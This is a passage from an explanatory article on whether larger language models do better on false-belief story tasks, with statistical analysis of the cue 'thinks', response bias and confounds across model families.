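Here k is the number of estimated quantities and L is the likelihood of the data. Adding a useless predictor leaves L unchanged and raises k by one, so AIC rises by 2. Across the 41 models, the change in AIC ranged from 2 (no help) to about −8, and it improved by 1.57 on average with each tenfold increase in parameters (standard error 0.68, p = 0.03). OLMo 2 7B gave the best result even though the 13B version was more accurate, so the model that gets the most passages right doesn't necessarily best predict where people go wrong.

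These are small improvements. An AIC change of −8 corresponds to an LR of 10, which is about the threshold a single result among 41 would have to reach. The trend with size is also weaker than the trend for accuracy, with a confidence interval of about 0.2 to 3 AIC points per tenfold increase in size.

*Vectors from Larger Language Models Predict Human Reading Time and fMRI Data* (2025) found that larger models predict these data less well once the comparison controls for "dimensionality expansion". Language models represent each word internally as a vector, or list of numbers. Larger models have longer vectors, which give a regression more predictors, so they can fit human data better without resembling people more. The survey avoids this problem because every model contributes one number per passage, its log odds. Still, the finding is a reason not to assume that larger models are more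 humanlike in general.

In the last test, Trott and colleagues reversed the order, starting with a model's log odds and testing whether adding the knowledge state improved predictions of people's answers. If a model had fully captured how people respond to what Sean saw, adding the knowledge state would not have helped. It improved the predictions for all 41 models and for the seven larger ones, for which the LR ranged from 117.6 to 174.5. The knowledge state therefore adds a great deal to predictions based on a model's log odds, which add little to predictions based on the knowledge state.

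A simpler comparison supports the same conclusion. Attentive readers chose Start about 65 percentage points more often in the False Belief condition than in the True Belief condition. The difference was 13 points for the average model and 49 for the best, OLMo 2 13B. Under the lenient exclusion rule, the human difference shrinks to about 46 points, so people still outperform the typical model but no longer outperform every model in the sample.

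A model can also fail the regression test even if its average response to the knowledge state is as strong as the human one. Its log odds vary from passage to passage for reasons unrelated to belief, such as how common the word "basket" is, so they are an imperfect stand-in for the knowledge state. Adding the exact label will then improve the predictions. Failing the test therefore shows that a model doesn't reproduce the human pattern in full, but measuring the shortfall requires comparing the Start answers.

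Although people differed from the models in other ways, the word "thinks" in the last sentence shifted people's answers towards Start about as much as it shifted the median model's. It shifted larger models' answers more than small models' answers.

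## Opposite trends for true and false beliefs

The survey of 41 models measured the effect of size on accuracy averaged over the two knowledge states. Kouwenhoven and colleagues analysed the states separately and found that larger models did better on the False Belief passages but worse on the True Belief passages. The True Belief result is surprising because those passages should be easier. Sean saw Anna move the book, so a model can answer correctly just by tracking where the book is.

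### Seventeen models from six families

The sample ran from a 270-million-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 to 70-billion-parameter versions of K2-V2 and Meta's Llama 3.1. The other families were OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3. (Kouwenhoven and colleagues count 17 models, but their list has 18 if each size in each family counts once.) The models came in base and instruction-tuned variants. OLMo 3 and Qwen 3 also came in reasoning variants, which are further trained to work through a problem in writing before answering.

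Trott and colleagues had reduced each model to a single accuracy score before looking for an effect of size. Kouwenhoven and colleagues used every answer as a data point, in a logistic regression that predicts the log odds of a correct answer:

ln [p / (1 − p)] = family baseline + size × variant × knowledge state × cue

Here p is the probability of a correct answer. The multiplication signs stand for each property's separate effect plus the effects of all their combinations, for a total of 24 coefficients. The regression is Bayesian, so each coefficient has a 95% credible interval, a range with a 95% probability of containing the true value if the regression's assumptions hold.

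Each family has its own baseline in the regression, so a family whose models are all unusually good distorts the estimated effect of size less than it would in the 41-model survey. But the regression assumes that size matters equally in every family, and it has no term for the 12 scenarios. It therefore treats passages with the same plot as independent, so its intervals are probably too narrow.

The slope of 0.05 log odds per billion parameters (interval 0.04 to 0.07) comes from this regression. Kouwenhoven and colleagues plot the trends for the two knowledge states but report no separate slope for True Belief. They conclude that size helps, but not in every case.

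### What the gap between the conditions measures

Falling True Belief accuracy looks like a loss of sensitivity, but it need not be one. With F and T again standing for the shares of Start answers in the False Belief and True Belief conditions, let S be their average (the overall share of Start answers) and D the difference F − T. Then

False Belief accuracy = F = S + D/2

True Belief accuracy = 1 − T = 1 − S + D/2

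Greater sensitivity (a larger D) raises both accuracies equally. A stronger lean towards Start (a larger S) raises the first and lowers the second. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

False Belief accuracy − True Belief accuracy = 2S − 1

D cancels out, so the gap between the two accuracies depends only on how often a model answers Start. The opposite trends therefore show that larger models answer Start more often, but not whether they are more or less sensitive to what Sean knows.

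Kouwenhoven and colleagues instead take the diverging accuracies of the OLMo 2 models as a sign that these models are sensitive to the character's knowledge "but in different respects". Yet a model that answered Start regardless of what Sean saw would have the largest possible gap between conditions, scoring 100% on one and 0% on the other.

Their results for OLMo 2 let us separate the two quantities. The first four rows below are the accuracies they report for each size at the end of its main training, each based on 48 passages. The last three rows are calculated from those accuracies.

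| | 1B | 7B | 13B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False Belief, "thinks" | 29% | 56% | 94% | 98% |
| False Belief, "goes to get" | 25% | 4% | 54% | 83% |
| True Belief, "thinks" | 75% | 69% | 19% | 35% |
| True Belief, "goes to get" | 77% | 100% | 90% | 75% |
| Overall accuracy | 52% | 57% | 64% | 73% |
| Share of Start answers (S) | 26% | 23% | 60% | 68% |
| Difference in Start answers (D), in points | 3 | 15 | 28 | 46 |

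Sensitivity (D) rises with each step up in model size. Between the 7B and 32B models, it rises by 31 points, which alone would have added about 16 points to accuracy in each condition. But the share of Start answers also rises by 45 points, so True Belief accuracy falls by 29 points (16 − 45) and False Belief accuracy rises by 60 (16 + 45, allowing for rounding). The 32B model does worse than the 7B model on True Belief passages even though its answers depend more on what the character saw.

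The bias changes direction as model size increases. The two smaller models favour End, the object's real location, while the two larger ones favour Start. The bias doesn't simply grow with size, since the 32B model is slightly closer to an even split than the 1B model.

If the passages were independent, the standard error of D would be about 6 points, so chance could easily account for the 1B model's 3 points but not for the rise from 7B to 32B. The four models all come from one family, so their results can't establish that the same pattern holds in the other five families.

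D can understate sensitivity when a model gives one answer much more often than the other. In the passages with "thinks", the 13B model answers Start so often that there is little room for a difference, and its D is 12.5 points, compared with 25 for the 7B model. The signal detection measure d′, which accounts for this kind of bias, is about 0.65 for both models and 1.66 for the 32B model.

Kouwenhoven and colleagues argue that we can fairly attribute theory of mind to a model only if its accuracy doesn't depend on the knowledge state. By the equation above, this means the model must have no bias. That requirement is reasonable alongside high accuracy, but on its own, a model that guessed at random would meet it. People don't quite meet it. Kouwenhoven and colleagues note that adults find the True Belief passages somewhat harder, though the asymmetry is much smaller than in models.

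### The effect of "thinks"

Much of the lean towards Start depends on the final sentence. OLMo 2 13B answers Start 88% of the time after "thinks the book is in the" and 32% of the time after "goes to get the book from the". Trott and colleagues first noticed this effect in GPT-3, whose log odds of Start against End were 2.93 higher with "thinks" than with "goes to get".

In the 17-model survey, the implicit wording made False Belief passages harder and True Belief passages easier. Kouwenhoven and colleagues report a coefficient of −1.11 for the implicit cue and +2.07 for its combination with the True Belief condition.

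These numbers mean different things depending on how the regression codes its categories, which the paper doesn't state. The analysis used R, which by default takes the alphabetically first category of each property as the reference. A coefficient for one property then describes its effect when all the others are at their reference values, which here would be base models, False Belief and the explicit cue. Another common coding gives effects averaged over the other properties.

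The published results fit the default, under which the implicit cue changes the log odds of a correct answer by −1.11 in False Belief passages and by −1.11 + 2.07 = +0.96 in True Belief passages. This matches the crossover that Kouwenhoven and colleagues describe. Under the averaging code, the changes would be about −2.15 and −0.08, so the implicit cue would not help with True Belief passages. The OLMo 2 results also rule out a general penalty for implicit wording, because the four models average 64% with it and 59% with "thinks".

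So the −1.11 most likely applies only to False Belief passages, although the paper presents it as a general effect. By the same reasoning, the 0.05 per billion parameters is probably the slope for base models on False Belief passages that end with "thinks", not an average over all passages.

The crossover is simpler when the outcome is a Start answer instead of a correct one. Start is right in one condition and wrong in the other, so the two changes become −1.11 and −0.96. The implicit wording therefore makes Start less likely than "thinks" does, by nearly the same amount whether or not the character saw the move. Scoring by correctness makes this effect look like a gain in one condition and a loss in the other.

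The size of this effect is close to what Trott and colleagues found in the 41-model survey. They converted each model's log odds into a choice of Start or End so they could fit the same regression to models and people. The effect of the implicit cue was −1.08 in the median model and −1.02 in people. The human effect means that "thinks" multiplies the odds of a Start answer by about 2.8, which would raise a 50% probability of answering Start to 73%. It fell at the 49th percentile of the models' effects.

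The cue effect is therefore very different from the effect of the knowledge state, which was larger in people than in any of the 41 models. Trott and colleagues suggest that a learner could pick up the association between "thinks" and mistaken beliefs from how people use the word. To use the knowledge state, the learner may also have to represent the scene and what each character knows about it, which may be harder to learn from text.

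The effect doesn't seem to depend on reasoning about Sean. Rivière and colleagues changed the name in the last sentence to that of the character who moved the object and so always knows where it is. OLMo 2 13B still favoured the old location after "thinks". The choice of wording changed its odds by a factor of about nine (3.19 in base-2 log odds).

### Why "thinks" might suggest a mistake

Linguists distinguish factive verbs, such as "know", from non-factive verbs, such as "think". Kouwenhoven and colleagues compare "Alex knows that Bo went to the store" with "Alex thinks that Bo went to the store". The first sentence presupposes that Bo went, and the second doesn't. A speaker who was sure that Bo had gone would normally choose the first, so a listener who hears "thinks" can infer that the speaker either doesn't know whether Bo went or believes that Bo didn't. This weak implication is called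 an anti-presupposition.

If people mostly write "thinks" when a belief may differ from the facts, a model that learns to predict their writing should learn to expect a difference. After "Sean thinks the book is in the", it would then give more probability to the place where the book is not. This would make the model more accurate when Sean missed the move but less accurate when he saw it. The same explanation would also account for the effect in people.

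The 192 passages can't isolate the verb's effect, however, because the two endings differ in other ways. People usually get things from where they are, so "goes to get the book from the" may push answers towards End as much as "thinks" pushes them towards Start. OLMo 2 shows signs of both effects. The 7B model answers Start in 44% of passages with "thinks", which is nearly even, but in only 2% with "goes to get". The 13B model leans more strongly after "thinks" than after "goes to get".

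A third ending with "knows" would be a good test because it would change almost nothing in the sentence except the verb, and the linguistic account predicts a shift towards End. Kouwenhoven and colleagues acknowledge that their result is based on two verbs and suggest adding others, such as "believe" and "assume". They also found that adding a "think" vector to the internal activity of OLMo 2 7B moved its answers largely as expected, but they derived the vector from the same two endings.

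*Why Do Children From Age 4 Fail True Belief Tasks?* (Schidelko and Rakoczy, 2025) describes a similar reversal in children, which several laboratories have found. Before about age four, children tend to pass True Belief tasks and fail False Belief tasks. Then they start to pass the False Belief tasks and fail the True Belief ones, and they don't reliably pass both until about age eight to ten. The 1B and 7B versions of OLMo 2 resemble the youngest group, and the two larger versions resemble the middle one.

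Psychologists disagree about why the middle group fails. On one account, these children don't yet reason about beliefs but follow a rule that people who can't see an object will look in the wrong place. The rule gives the wrong answer when a character sees the move, leaves and comes back, as Sean does. On the other, they understand beliefs, but the question confuses them. Asking what somebody believes usually makes sense only if that person could be wrong, so the children look for a mistake.

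Schidelko and Rakoczy tested 165 children aged four to seven. In the most informative condition, they added a second character with a false belief, so that there was a reason to ask about the first character's true belief. Children then did well on both questions, even though the first character had left and come back. Fabricius, who defends the first account, replied that only the oldest children had done well. Rakoczy and Schidelko (2026), in *More Evidence for the Standard Account of Theory of Mind Development*, answer that among children who had passed a False Belief screening test, every age group got at least 75% right. They concede that this analysis was exploratory and that their main analysis gave some support to both accounts.

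In OLMo 2, a rule about leaving the room can't be the main cause of the True Belief errors. Sean leaves in both versions, yet the 13B model gets 90% right when the ending uses "goes to get" and 19% when it uses "thinks". An explanation based on wording fits better, but the parallel with children is loose because children in the middle group also make mistakes when asked where a character will look, whereas models do better when the sentence describes an action.

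### Whether the cue effect grows with size

The two surveys disagree on whether the effect of "thinks" on Start answers grows with model size. Trott and colleagues found that it increased by 2.04 log-odds units for each tenfold increase in parameters (standard error 0.63). The effect also appeared in all seven of the larger models they tested separately. Kouwenhoven and colleagues found that it was equally strong at every size, with a change of 0.01 per billion parameters and an interval from 0.00 to 0.03.

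Part of the disagreement comes from the units. The estimate of 0.01 per billion parameters adds up to 0.63 between 7 and 70 billion parameters, and the upper end of its interval adds up to 1.9, close to the 41-model survey's 2.04. Between 1 and 10 billion, even the upper end adds up to only 0.27. The surveys therefore conflict clearly over small models but much less over large ones. If the default coding applies, the 0.01 estimate also describes only base models on False Belief passages.

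A few extreme models may also have steepened the trend in the larger survey. Its cue coefficients ranged from +1.5 to −11.67. A coefficient of −11.67 means that "thinks" multiplies the odds of Start by more than 100,000. Logistic regression produces such values when nearly all the answers with one ending are Start and nearly all those with the other are End, because the coefficient then has no natural limit. The mean coefficient, −1.6, was considerably more negative than the median, −1.08.

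The OLMo 2 results support neither survey. The word "thinks" raises the share of Start answers by 3, 42, 55 and 27 percentage points, from the smallest model to the largest. In log odds, the effect is about 0.2, 3.6, 2.7 and 1.3, so it peaks at 7B and then declines. On both measures, the effect is very small at 1B and smaller at 32B than in the two middle models.

### Measuring size in billions or in tenfold increases

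The 17-model survey measures size in billions of parameters, and the 41-model survey measures it in tenfold increases. The next table compares OLMo 2's actual scores with the overall accuracy each slope would predict if a 1B model scored 50%.

| Parameters | 0.05 log odds per billion | 8 points per tenfold increase | OLMo 2, overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 50% | 50% | 52% |
| 7 billion | 57% | 57% | 57% |
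| 13 billion | 65% | 59% | 64% |
| 32 billion | 82% | 62% | 73% |
| 70 billion | 97% | 65% | – |

The predictions are almost the same up to 7 billion parameters but far apart at 70 billion. The predicted 97% is much too high. In Trott and colleagues' separate test, none of the seven larger models scored above 73.4%, including the Llama 3.1 70B that Kouwenhoven and colleagues used. This is further evidence that 0.05 is not an average slope. 0.05 is more plausible as a slope for False Belief passages with "thinks", since OLMo 2 32B already gets 98% of those right.

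The choice of scale also determines which models most influence the estimate. On the linear scale, the step from 32 to 70 billion parameters is more than five times as long as the whole range from 270 million to 7 billion. If each listed size counts once, the two 70B models account for about two thirds of the variation in size (the sum of squared distances from the mean) on the linear scale and about a quarter on a logarithmic scale. An unusual result from K2-V2 or Llama 3.1 70B could therefore change the slope per billion parameters considerably.

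A logarithmic scale suits these models better because developers tend to space the sizes in a family by multiples. It still implies a smooth change, which OLMo 2 doesn't show. OLMo 2's False Belief accuracy rises only from 27% to 30% between 1B and 7B, then to 74% at 13B.

### Base, instruction-tuned and reasoning variants

Kouwenhoven and colleagues also tested an idea about what instruction tuning adds. *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Van Duijn, Van Dijk and colleagues, 2023) had compared 11 models with children aged seven to ten. Instruction-tuned GPT models outperformed the other models and often the children, while base models mostly failed. Van Duijn and colleagues suggested that tuning rewards cooperative communication, in which a speaker must take the other person into account.

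If that is right, instruction-tuned variants should do better than base models regardless of what the character knows or how the passage ends. Kouwenhoven and colleagues report that the log odds of a correct answer improve by 0.33 for instruction-tuned variants and 0.74 for reasoning variants. They describe these as overall gains, but under the default coding they apply only to False Belief passages with "thinks". Adding the other published coefficients gives the changes in two more conditions.

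| Change from base models, in log odds of a correct answer | False Belief, "thinks" | False Belief, "goes to get" | True Belief, "thinks" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned | +0.33 | +0.70 | Not reported |
| Reasoning | +0.74 | −0.35 | −0.19 |

Instruction tuning helped most on False Belief passages that don't mention a belief, where base models were weak. Rivière and colleagues saw the same in OLMo 2 13B, whose accuracy improved markedly on those passages and hardly changed on passages with "thinks". This is consistent with the cooperative account, but also with a general shift towards Start after "goes to get". We would need the matching True Belief results to distinguish the two, and the paper gives no coefficient for those.

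The reasoning variants improved where "thinks" already favoured the right answer and got slightly worse in the other two conditions. Kouwenhoven and colleagues conclude that reasoning training makes models more dependent on the cue and reduces their broader competence. Dependence on the cue does increase in these estimates, but within the passages that end with "thinks", the two changes add up to +0.55. The reasoning variants therefore separated the knowledge states slightly better than base models, despite the fall in True Belief accuracy.

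These estimates are very uncertain. Only four models, two from OLMo 3 and two from Qwen 3, had a reasoning variant, and the interval for the extra penalty on implicit False Belief passages runs from −0.24 to −1.93. The test also used only the models' probabilities for the next word, so they could not reason before answering. The results therefore show how reasoning training changes a model's immediate guess, and a model that first wrote out who had seen what could well do better.

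In OLMo 2, the benefit of tuning depended on model size. False Belief accuracy improved somewhat in the smaller models, mainly after training on example answers and on people's preferences between answers, and least in the 32B model. True Belief accuracy mostly stayed the same but fell sharply in the 32B model. That model already got 91% of the False Belief passages right before tuning, so it could gain at most 9 points there, and tuning probably made its answers less sensitive to what the character knew. Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that the 32B model may be large enough to have learned the general form of false belief stories, in which the character is usually wrong, and to apply it even when the character saw everything.

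## Confounds in comparisons across model families

Both surveys compare models that different developers trained on different text, in some cases more than a year apart, so the models differ in many ways besides size. Researchers can adjust for a confound if they have measured it and it doesn't vary too closely with size. Many of the confounds in these samples don't meet both conditions.

### What varies along with size

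The amount of training text is the easiest confound to record. Trott and colleagues included it in their regression, while Kouwenhoven and colleagues only partly accounted for it by giving each model family its own baseline. Neither team adjusted for the quality of the text, which few developers describe in enough detail to measure.

In the 41-model survey, Pythia differs from the other four families (Gemma 2, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen 2.5) in several ways at once. EleutherAI released it in 2023, while the others came out from 2024 onwards. It was trained on the least text, has no instruction-tuned versions in the sample, and stops at 12 billion parameters, while the survey includes models with 32 billion. If the Pythia models scored low, any of these differences could be the reason.

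A standard formula gives the error that results from leaving a confound out of a regression:

estimated slope = true slope + γ × δ

Here γ is the effect of the confound on accuracy among models of the same size, and δ is how much the confound increases with each tenfold increase in parameters. The error is zero if either γ or δ is zero. It can also be negative, if larger models tend to have less of something that improves accuracy.

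Differences by release date show how large γ can be. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) tested 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. It compared older and newer models at equal training compute, estimated as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. Models released after November 2023 scored 7 percentage points higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and 19 points higher on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems.

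The newer models' lead over older ones vanished when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave every model the same further training on similar questions. They also recreated the lead by giving that training to only some of the older models. They concluded that the newer models had just been trained more on this type of task. Some developers now mix questions and answers into the main training text, and others choose their text partly by how much it improves benchmark scores.

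Suppose, for illustration, that being new also added 7 points on the false belief passages, and that the share of newer models in a sample rose by 50 percentage points with each tenfold increase in size. Leaving out release date would then add 3.5 points to the slope, nearly half of the 8 points Trott and colleagues estimated. Nobody has measured the real effect of release date on these passages. Newer models could well have trained on more false belief stories, because false belief tests for language models have multiplied since 2023. Kouwenhoven and colleagues searched OLMo's training data and ruled out copies of the 192 passages, but a model can also learn from other stories with the same plot.

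Tuning recipes differ too. Kouwenhoven and colleagues note that K2-V2's tuning used only example answers, while Llama 3's also used people's preferences between answers. The tuning of OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 used both and added a third stage, which rewards answers that a program can check. All of these models count as "instruction-tuned" in the regression. Because the two largest models in that survey are a K2-V2 and a Llama, an effect of the tuning recipe can look like an effect of size.

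Distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate the predictions of a larger one, makes parameter count a poor guide to the resources used to train a model. Google trained the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 this way, and it is the only size of Gemma in the 41-model survey. If distillation passes on some of the larger model's sensitivity to what characters know, it raises small models' scores and flattens the measured relationship between parameter count and sensitivity.

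The parameter count can be ambiguous. Mixtral 8x7B, for example, uses only some of its parameters for each token, and entering its total instead in the regression for the 41 models would raise its predicted accuracy by about 4.5 points. In very small models, much of the count can come from the table that turns words into numbers. The smallest model in Kouwenhoven and colleagues' survey, the 270-million-parameter Gemma 3, has about 170 million parameters in that table, according to Google, and about 100 million in the layers that combine information from different parts of a story.

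The numerical precision of a test can also change with model size. Kouwenhoven and colleagues ran models of up to 16 billion parameters with 32-bit numbers and larger ones with 16-bit numbers, which take half the memory. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, numbers between 16 and 32 are spaced 0.125 apart. If a model's raw scores for "box" and "basket" fall in that range, rounding can erase or reverse a preference as weak as that of invented model D, whose log odds were only 0.1 from zero. Rounding is very unlikely to explain a change as large as the 29-point fall in True Belief accuracy between OLMo 2 7B and 32B. Still, a regression can't separate precision from size in that survey unless we assume that the effect of size is smooth across the 16-billion mark. Running a few of the smaller models in both formats would show whether precision affects the results, and would take little compute.

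### How a pooled slope can mislead

A pooled regression fits one line through all the models and ignores which family each belongs to. The following scores are invented and cover five model sizes, each about three times as large as the last.

| | 1 billion | 3.2 billion | 10 billion | 32 billion | 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family A | 50% | 50% | 50% | – | – |
| Family B | – | – | 70% | 70% | 70% |

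Size makes no difference to scores within either family. Family B scores higher at every size, perhaps because its developer used better training text, and it also contains the larger models. As a result, a line fitted to both families together rises by 12 points for each tenfold increase in parameters. That line accounts for 60% of the variation in scores, compared with 44% for the three properties in Trott and colleagues' regression. A good fit therefore doesn't show that size, rather than family, explains the higher scores.

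The 12 points come from mixing two different slopes. The average model in family B is ten times as large as the average model in family A and scores 20 points higher, so the slope between families is 20. The slope within families is zero. The pooled slope is a weighted average of the two:

pooled slope = w × slope between families + (1 − w) × slope within families

The weight w is the share of the variation in the logarithm of model size that lies between families. In this example, w is 0.6, and 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 0 = 12.

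Mixing families can also hide a real effect of size. Suppose family C has A's three sizes and scores 60%, 65% and 70%, while family D has B's sizes and scores 50%, 55% and 60%. Within each family, accuracy rises by 10 points per tenfold increase in size. But D's average score is 10 points lower than C's, so the pooled slope is 0.6 × (−10) + 0.4 × 10 = −2, and larger models appear slightly worse. This could happen if one developer trained small models on a lot of high-quality text while another spent a similar budget on more parameters.

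Comparing models of similar size from different families can separate family differences from the effect of size. The two 10-billion-parameter models in the first example differ by 20 points, which can't be an effect of size. Pythia 12B and OLMo 2 13B allow a similar comparison between real families.

### What predicts performance besides size

Several studies have looked for properties other than size that predict how well models do across many tests. None used false belief passages, but they show how much families can differ.

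In *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) collected 92 base models with 11 million to 110 billion parameters. They trained one program to predict benchmark scores from only parameter count and number of training tokens, and another that also used facts about each model's architecture and training text. The second program's average error was lower on every benchmark, by 3% to 28%.

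The additional facts improved predictions most on Lambada, which asks for the missing last word of a passage and is the benchmark closest in format to the 192 passages. Always guessing the median score gave an average error of 16.9 percentage points. Using parameter and token counts reduced the error to 9.5 points, and adding the other facts reduced it to 6.9. On MMLU, with five worked examples in the prompt, the errors were 12.3, 4.0 and 3.5 points. Parameter and token counts therefore predicted general knowledge much better than the ability to finish a passage.

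Most of the influential additions described the training text. Liu and colleagues found that models whose training text was more than about 20% to 25% code wrote better code but scored lower on several tests of ordinary language. Architectural choices unrelated to scale had only minor effects. Because these patterns came from existing models, they then trained 460-million-parameter models on different mixtures of text, and the results largely matched their predictions.

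Some of the improvement in prediction may come from recognising model families. A program can often identify a model's family from the proportion of code in its training text, and then predict the model's score from the scores of others in the family, even if code has no effect on the test. Liu and colleagues checked their predictions on models held out from the program's training set, but this rules out the shortcut only if the rest of each model's family was held out too.

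Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, treated differences between families as part of the pattern to be explained. They compared 77 base models from 21 families on a range of standard benchmarks and reduced the scores to a few underlying measures of capability. One measure accounted for nearly 80% of the variation. For a model m in family f, they wrote the relationship as

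capability of m ≈ θ(f) × log(training compute of m) + ν(f)

Both the slope θ and the starting level ν depend on the family. Within a family, this line fitted closely (R² above 0.9), but families used very different amounts of compute to reach the same capability. Ruan and colleagues describe this as a difference in how efficiently families turn compute into capability.

This result supports the idea that scaling up one developer's method usually improves general performance. It doesn't isolate the effect of parameter count, because compute is proportional to parameters times tokens. It also implies that larger models in a family will tend to do better on almost any test that draws on general capability. A positive slope on the false belief passages would therefore be unsurprising, even if it had nothing to do with beliefs specifically.

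Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, developed the earlier work on practice into a general method. They gave 61 models from six families, all with fewer than 14 billion parameters, the same training on each of 24 benchmarks separately before testing them on it. They then measured how closely the benchmarks' rankings of the models agreed, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones.

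With the extra training, average agreement between benchmarks rose from 0.51 to 0.74. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks put a pair of models in the same order about 87% of the time, up from 76%. A single underlying measure could explain 85% of the variation in scores, up from 69%, and 93% among Qwen models alone. This measure was closely related to training compute both with and without the extra training. Zhang and colleagues suggest that much of the remaining variation in ordinary scores comes from unequal practice.

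The same method would be hard to apply to false belief. Zhang and colleagues used only benchmarks with at least 1,000 training examples, and the 192 passages are built on 12 plots. Researchers would have to write many new stories, and a model trained on them might learn to associate words such as "watches" with the new location. The training would also make it harder to tell how much a model had learned from ordinary text. But it could still show whether small models do worse because they can't do the task or because they have seen fewer examples of it.

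### Why 41 models are not 41 independent cases

A significance test for a regression normally assumes that the data points are independent. Models in the same family don't meet this assumption, because they share much of their training text and method. Trott and colleagues correlated the log odds of every pair of models across the passages and found that models clustered strongly by family. More accurate models also resembled one another.

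The sample contains even closer relatives. Most of the 21 instruction-tuned models are descendants of base models that are also in the survey. Since Pythia contributed only base models, the tuned models outnumber the base models in the other four families, so some base models probably have several tuned descendants. One of them is OLMo 2 13B. Trott and colleagues report that its tuned variants and its base version were the best performers, which means that the top of the ranking reflects the success of one original training run. (The base version's place there also suggests that tuning added less than the roughly 10 points implied by comparing the survey with Kouwenhoven and colleagues' scores.)

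Counting related models as independent cases can make a result look far more certain than it is. With the six models in families A and B, the pooled slope of 12 points has a p-value of 0.07, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. If each model also had a tuned version with the same score, the slope would still be 12 but the p-value would fall to 0.003, even though the six duplicates add no information about the effect of size.

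Statisticians who work with surveys measure this loss of information with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

effective number of cases = number of cases / design effect

Here m is the average number of models in a family, and ρ is the correlation between the regression residuals of models in the same family. With 41 models in five families, m is 8.2. Trott and colleagues don't report ρ, so the table uses assumed values.

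| Assumed correlation (ρ) | Design effect | Effective number of models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 41 |
| 0.2 | 2.4 | 17 |
| 0.5 | 4.6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 6.8 | 6 |

Differences in family size reduce the effective number of models further. Gemma 2 and Llama 3 contributed only two models each, one base and one tuned, which leaves 37 for the other three families. With an assumed within-family correlation of 0.5, the sample is equivalent to at most about 7 independent models, compared with 9 if the families were equal in size.

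These figures apply to an average over the whole sample, or to the effect of a property that is the same for every model in a family. For other properties, an approximate formula is

design effect ≈ 1 + (m − 1) × ρₓ × ρ

where ρₓ is how similar the members of a family are in the property itself. Training tokens are often the same throughout a family, so ρₓ is close to 1 and the loss is nearly complete. The coefficient for tokens then depends on little more than five different values, one for each family.

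Parameter counts vary much more within families. If ρₓ is 0.2 for size and ρ is 0.5, the design effect is about 1.7, and the standard error of the slope rises from 2 points to about 2.6. The slope would still be well above zero under a large-sample test. With only five families, a more cautious convention assigns the estimate four degrees of freedom, which widens the 95% interval to roughly 1 to 15 points per tenfold increase in size. Under these assumptions, accuracy still rises with size, but the size of the increase is very uncertain.

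Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues handled this problem with clustered standard errors, which allow for any pattern of similarity within a family. These are reliable only with a fair number of families, and five is too few. Widening the interval also doesn't remove confounding. In the example of families A and B, the correct standard error would be larger, but the estimated slope would still be 12 points even though the true effect of size is zero.

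### Regressions that account for families

Removing differences between families from the slope itself requires a different regression. The simplest gives each family its own intercept, or baseline, and fits one slope for all of them. Another also gives each family its own slope. A within-and-between regression splits size into two predictors, the average size in a model's family and the model's distance from that average. The table shows how each would describe the invented families.

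| Regression | Points per tenfold increase, families A and B | Points per tenfold increase, families C and D |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 12 | −2 |
| Family intercepts, shared slope | 0 | 10 |
| Family intercepts and slopes | 0 and 0 | 10 and 10 |
| Within and between | 0 within, 20 between | 10 within, −10 between |

Trott and colleagues used a pooled regression with no term for family. Adding family intercepts would be easy, since it requires only the 41 scores and a family label for each model. But the intercepts would absorb nearly all the differences in training text, making the tokens coefficient almost impossible to estimate. Gemma 2 and Llama 3 would also no longer affect the slope on size, because each has only one size in the main sample and so provides no evidence of what happens when its developer trains a larger model.

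These two families would still be useful for studying instruction tuning, because each has a base model and a tuned model of the same size. Comparing each tuned model with its own base model would be better than comparing the group averages, because the base group includes all the Pythia models and the tuned group includes none. Some of the 6-point gap between the groups may therefore come from differences between families.

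Kouwenhoven and colleagues included an intercept for each model family and report variation among families of 0.34. If this is a standard deviation in log odds, which is what their software normally reports, a family one standard deviation above average would score 58% where the average family scores 50%. This 8-point difference is about as large as the gain that the 41-model survey associates with ten times as many parameters.

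The regression uses random intercepts for model families, so it assumes that the family baselines come from one normal distribution and pulls unusual families towards the average. This is sensible when each family has few models, but it lets some of the differences between families affect the slope for model size. To isolate the within-family slope, the regression must either estimate each family's intercept freely or include each family's average model size as a separate predictor.

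A shared slope also gives families very unequal influence, because each counts in proportion to how much its model sizes vary. When size is measured in billions, as in Kouwenhoven and colleagues' regression, a family with an 8-billion and a 70-billion model would have about 3.5 times as much influence as OLMo 2 with its four sizes. On a logarithmic scale, OLMo 2 would have about 2.7 times as much influence as the two-model family. If size helps more in some families than in others, the two scales can therefore give different answers even after the regression removes all baseline differences.

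Separate slopes avoid this averaging, but they require more data than most families provide. Ruan and colleagues point out that developers usually train open models at only three to five sizes, too few for reliable predictions about scaling. In the 41-model survey, only OLMo 2, Pythia and Qwen 2.5 could have their own slopes. One compromise is to let the slopes vary around a common average, as Trott and colleagues did for the 12 scenarios in their tests of individual models. With three usable families, though, the estimate of how much the slopes vary would be very rough.

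Linguists have long dealt with the same difficulty, which they call Galton's problem, because related languages inherit features from common ancestors. Jäger (2026), in *Computational Typology*, illustrates it with a reported link between the number of people who speak a language and the number of distinct sounds it uses. Across 1,182 languages, the pooled correlation on logarithmic scales was 0.39, but it was 0.58 between language families and −0.07 within them. Jäger concluded that a third factor, probably connected with geography and history, accounts for the link.

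A second example shows that a correlation can remain after adjusting for family. Languages that put grammatical markers at the front of words also tend to put prepositions before nouns. With family baselines, the correlation within families was positive but far too uncertain to interpret. When Jäger instead used a family tree that recorded how closely each pair of languages was related, the correlation was clearly positive (0.35, with an interval from 0.07 to 0.62).

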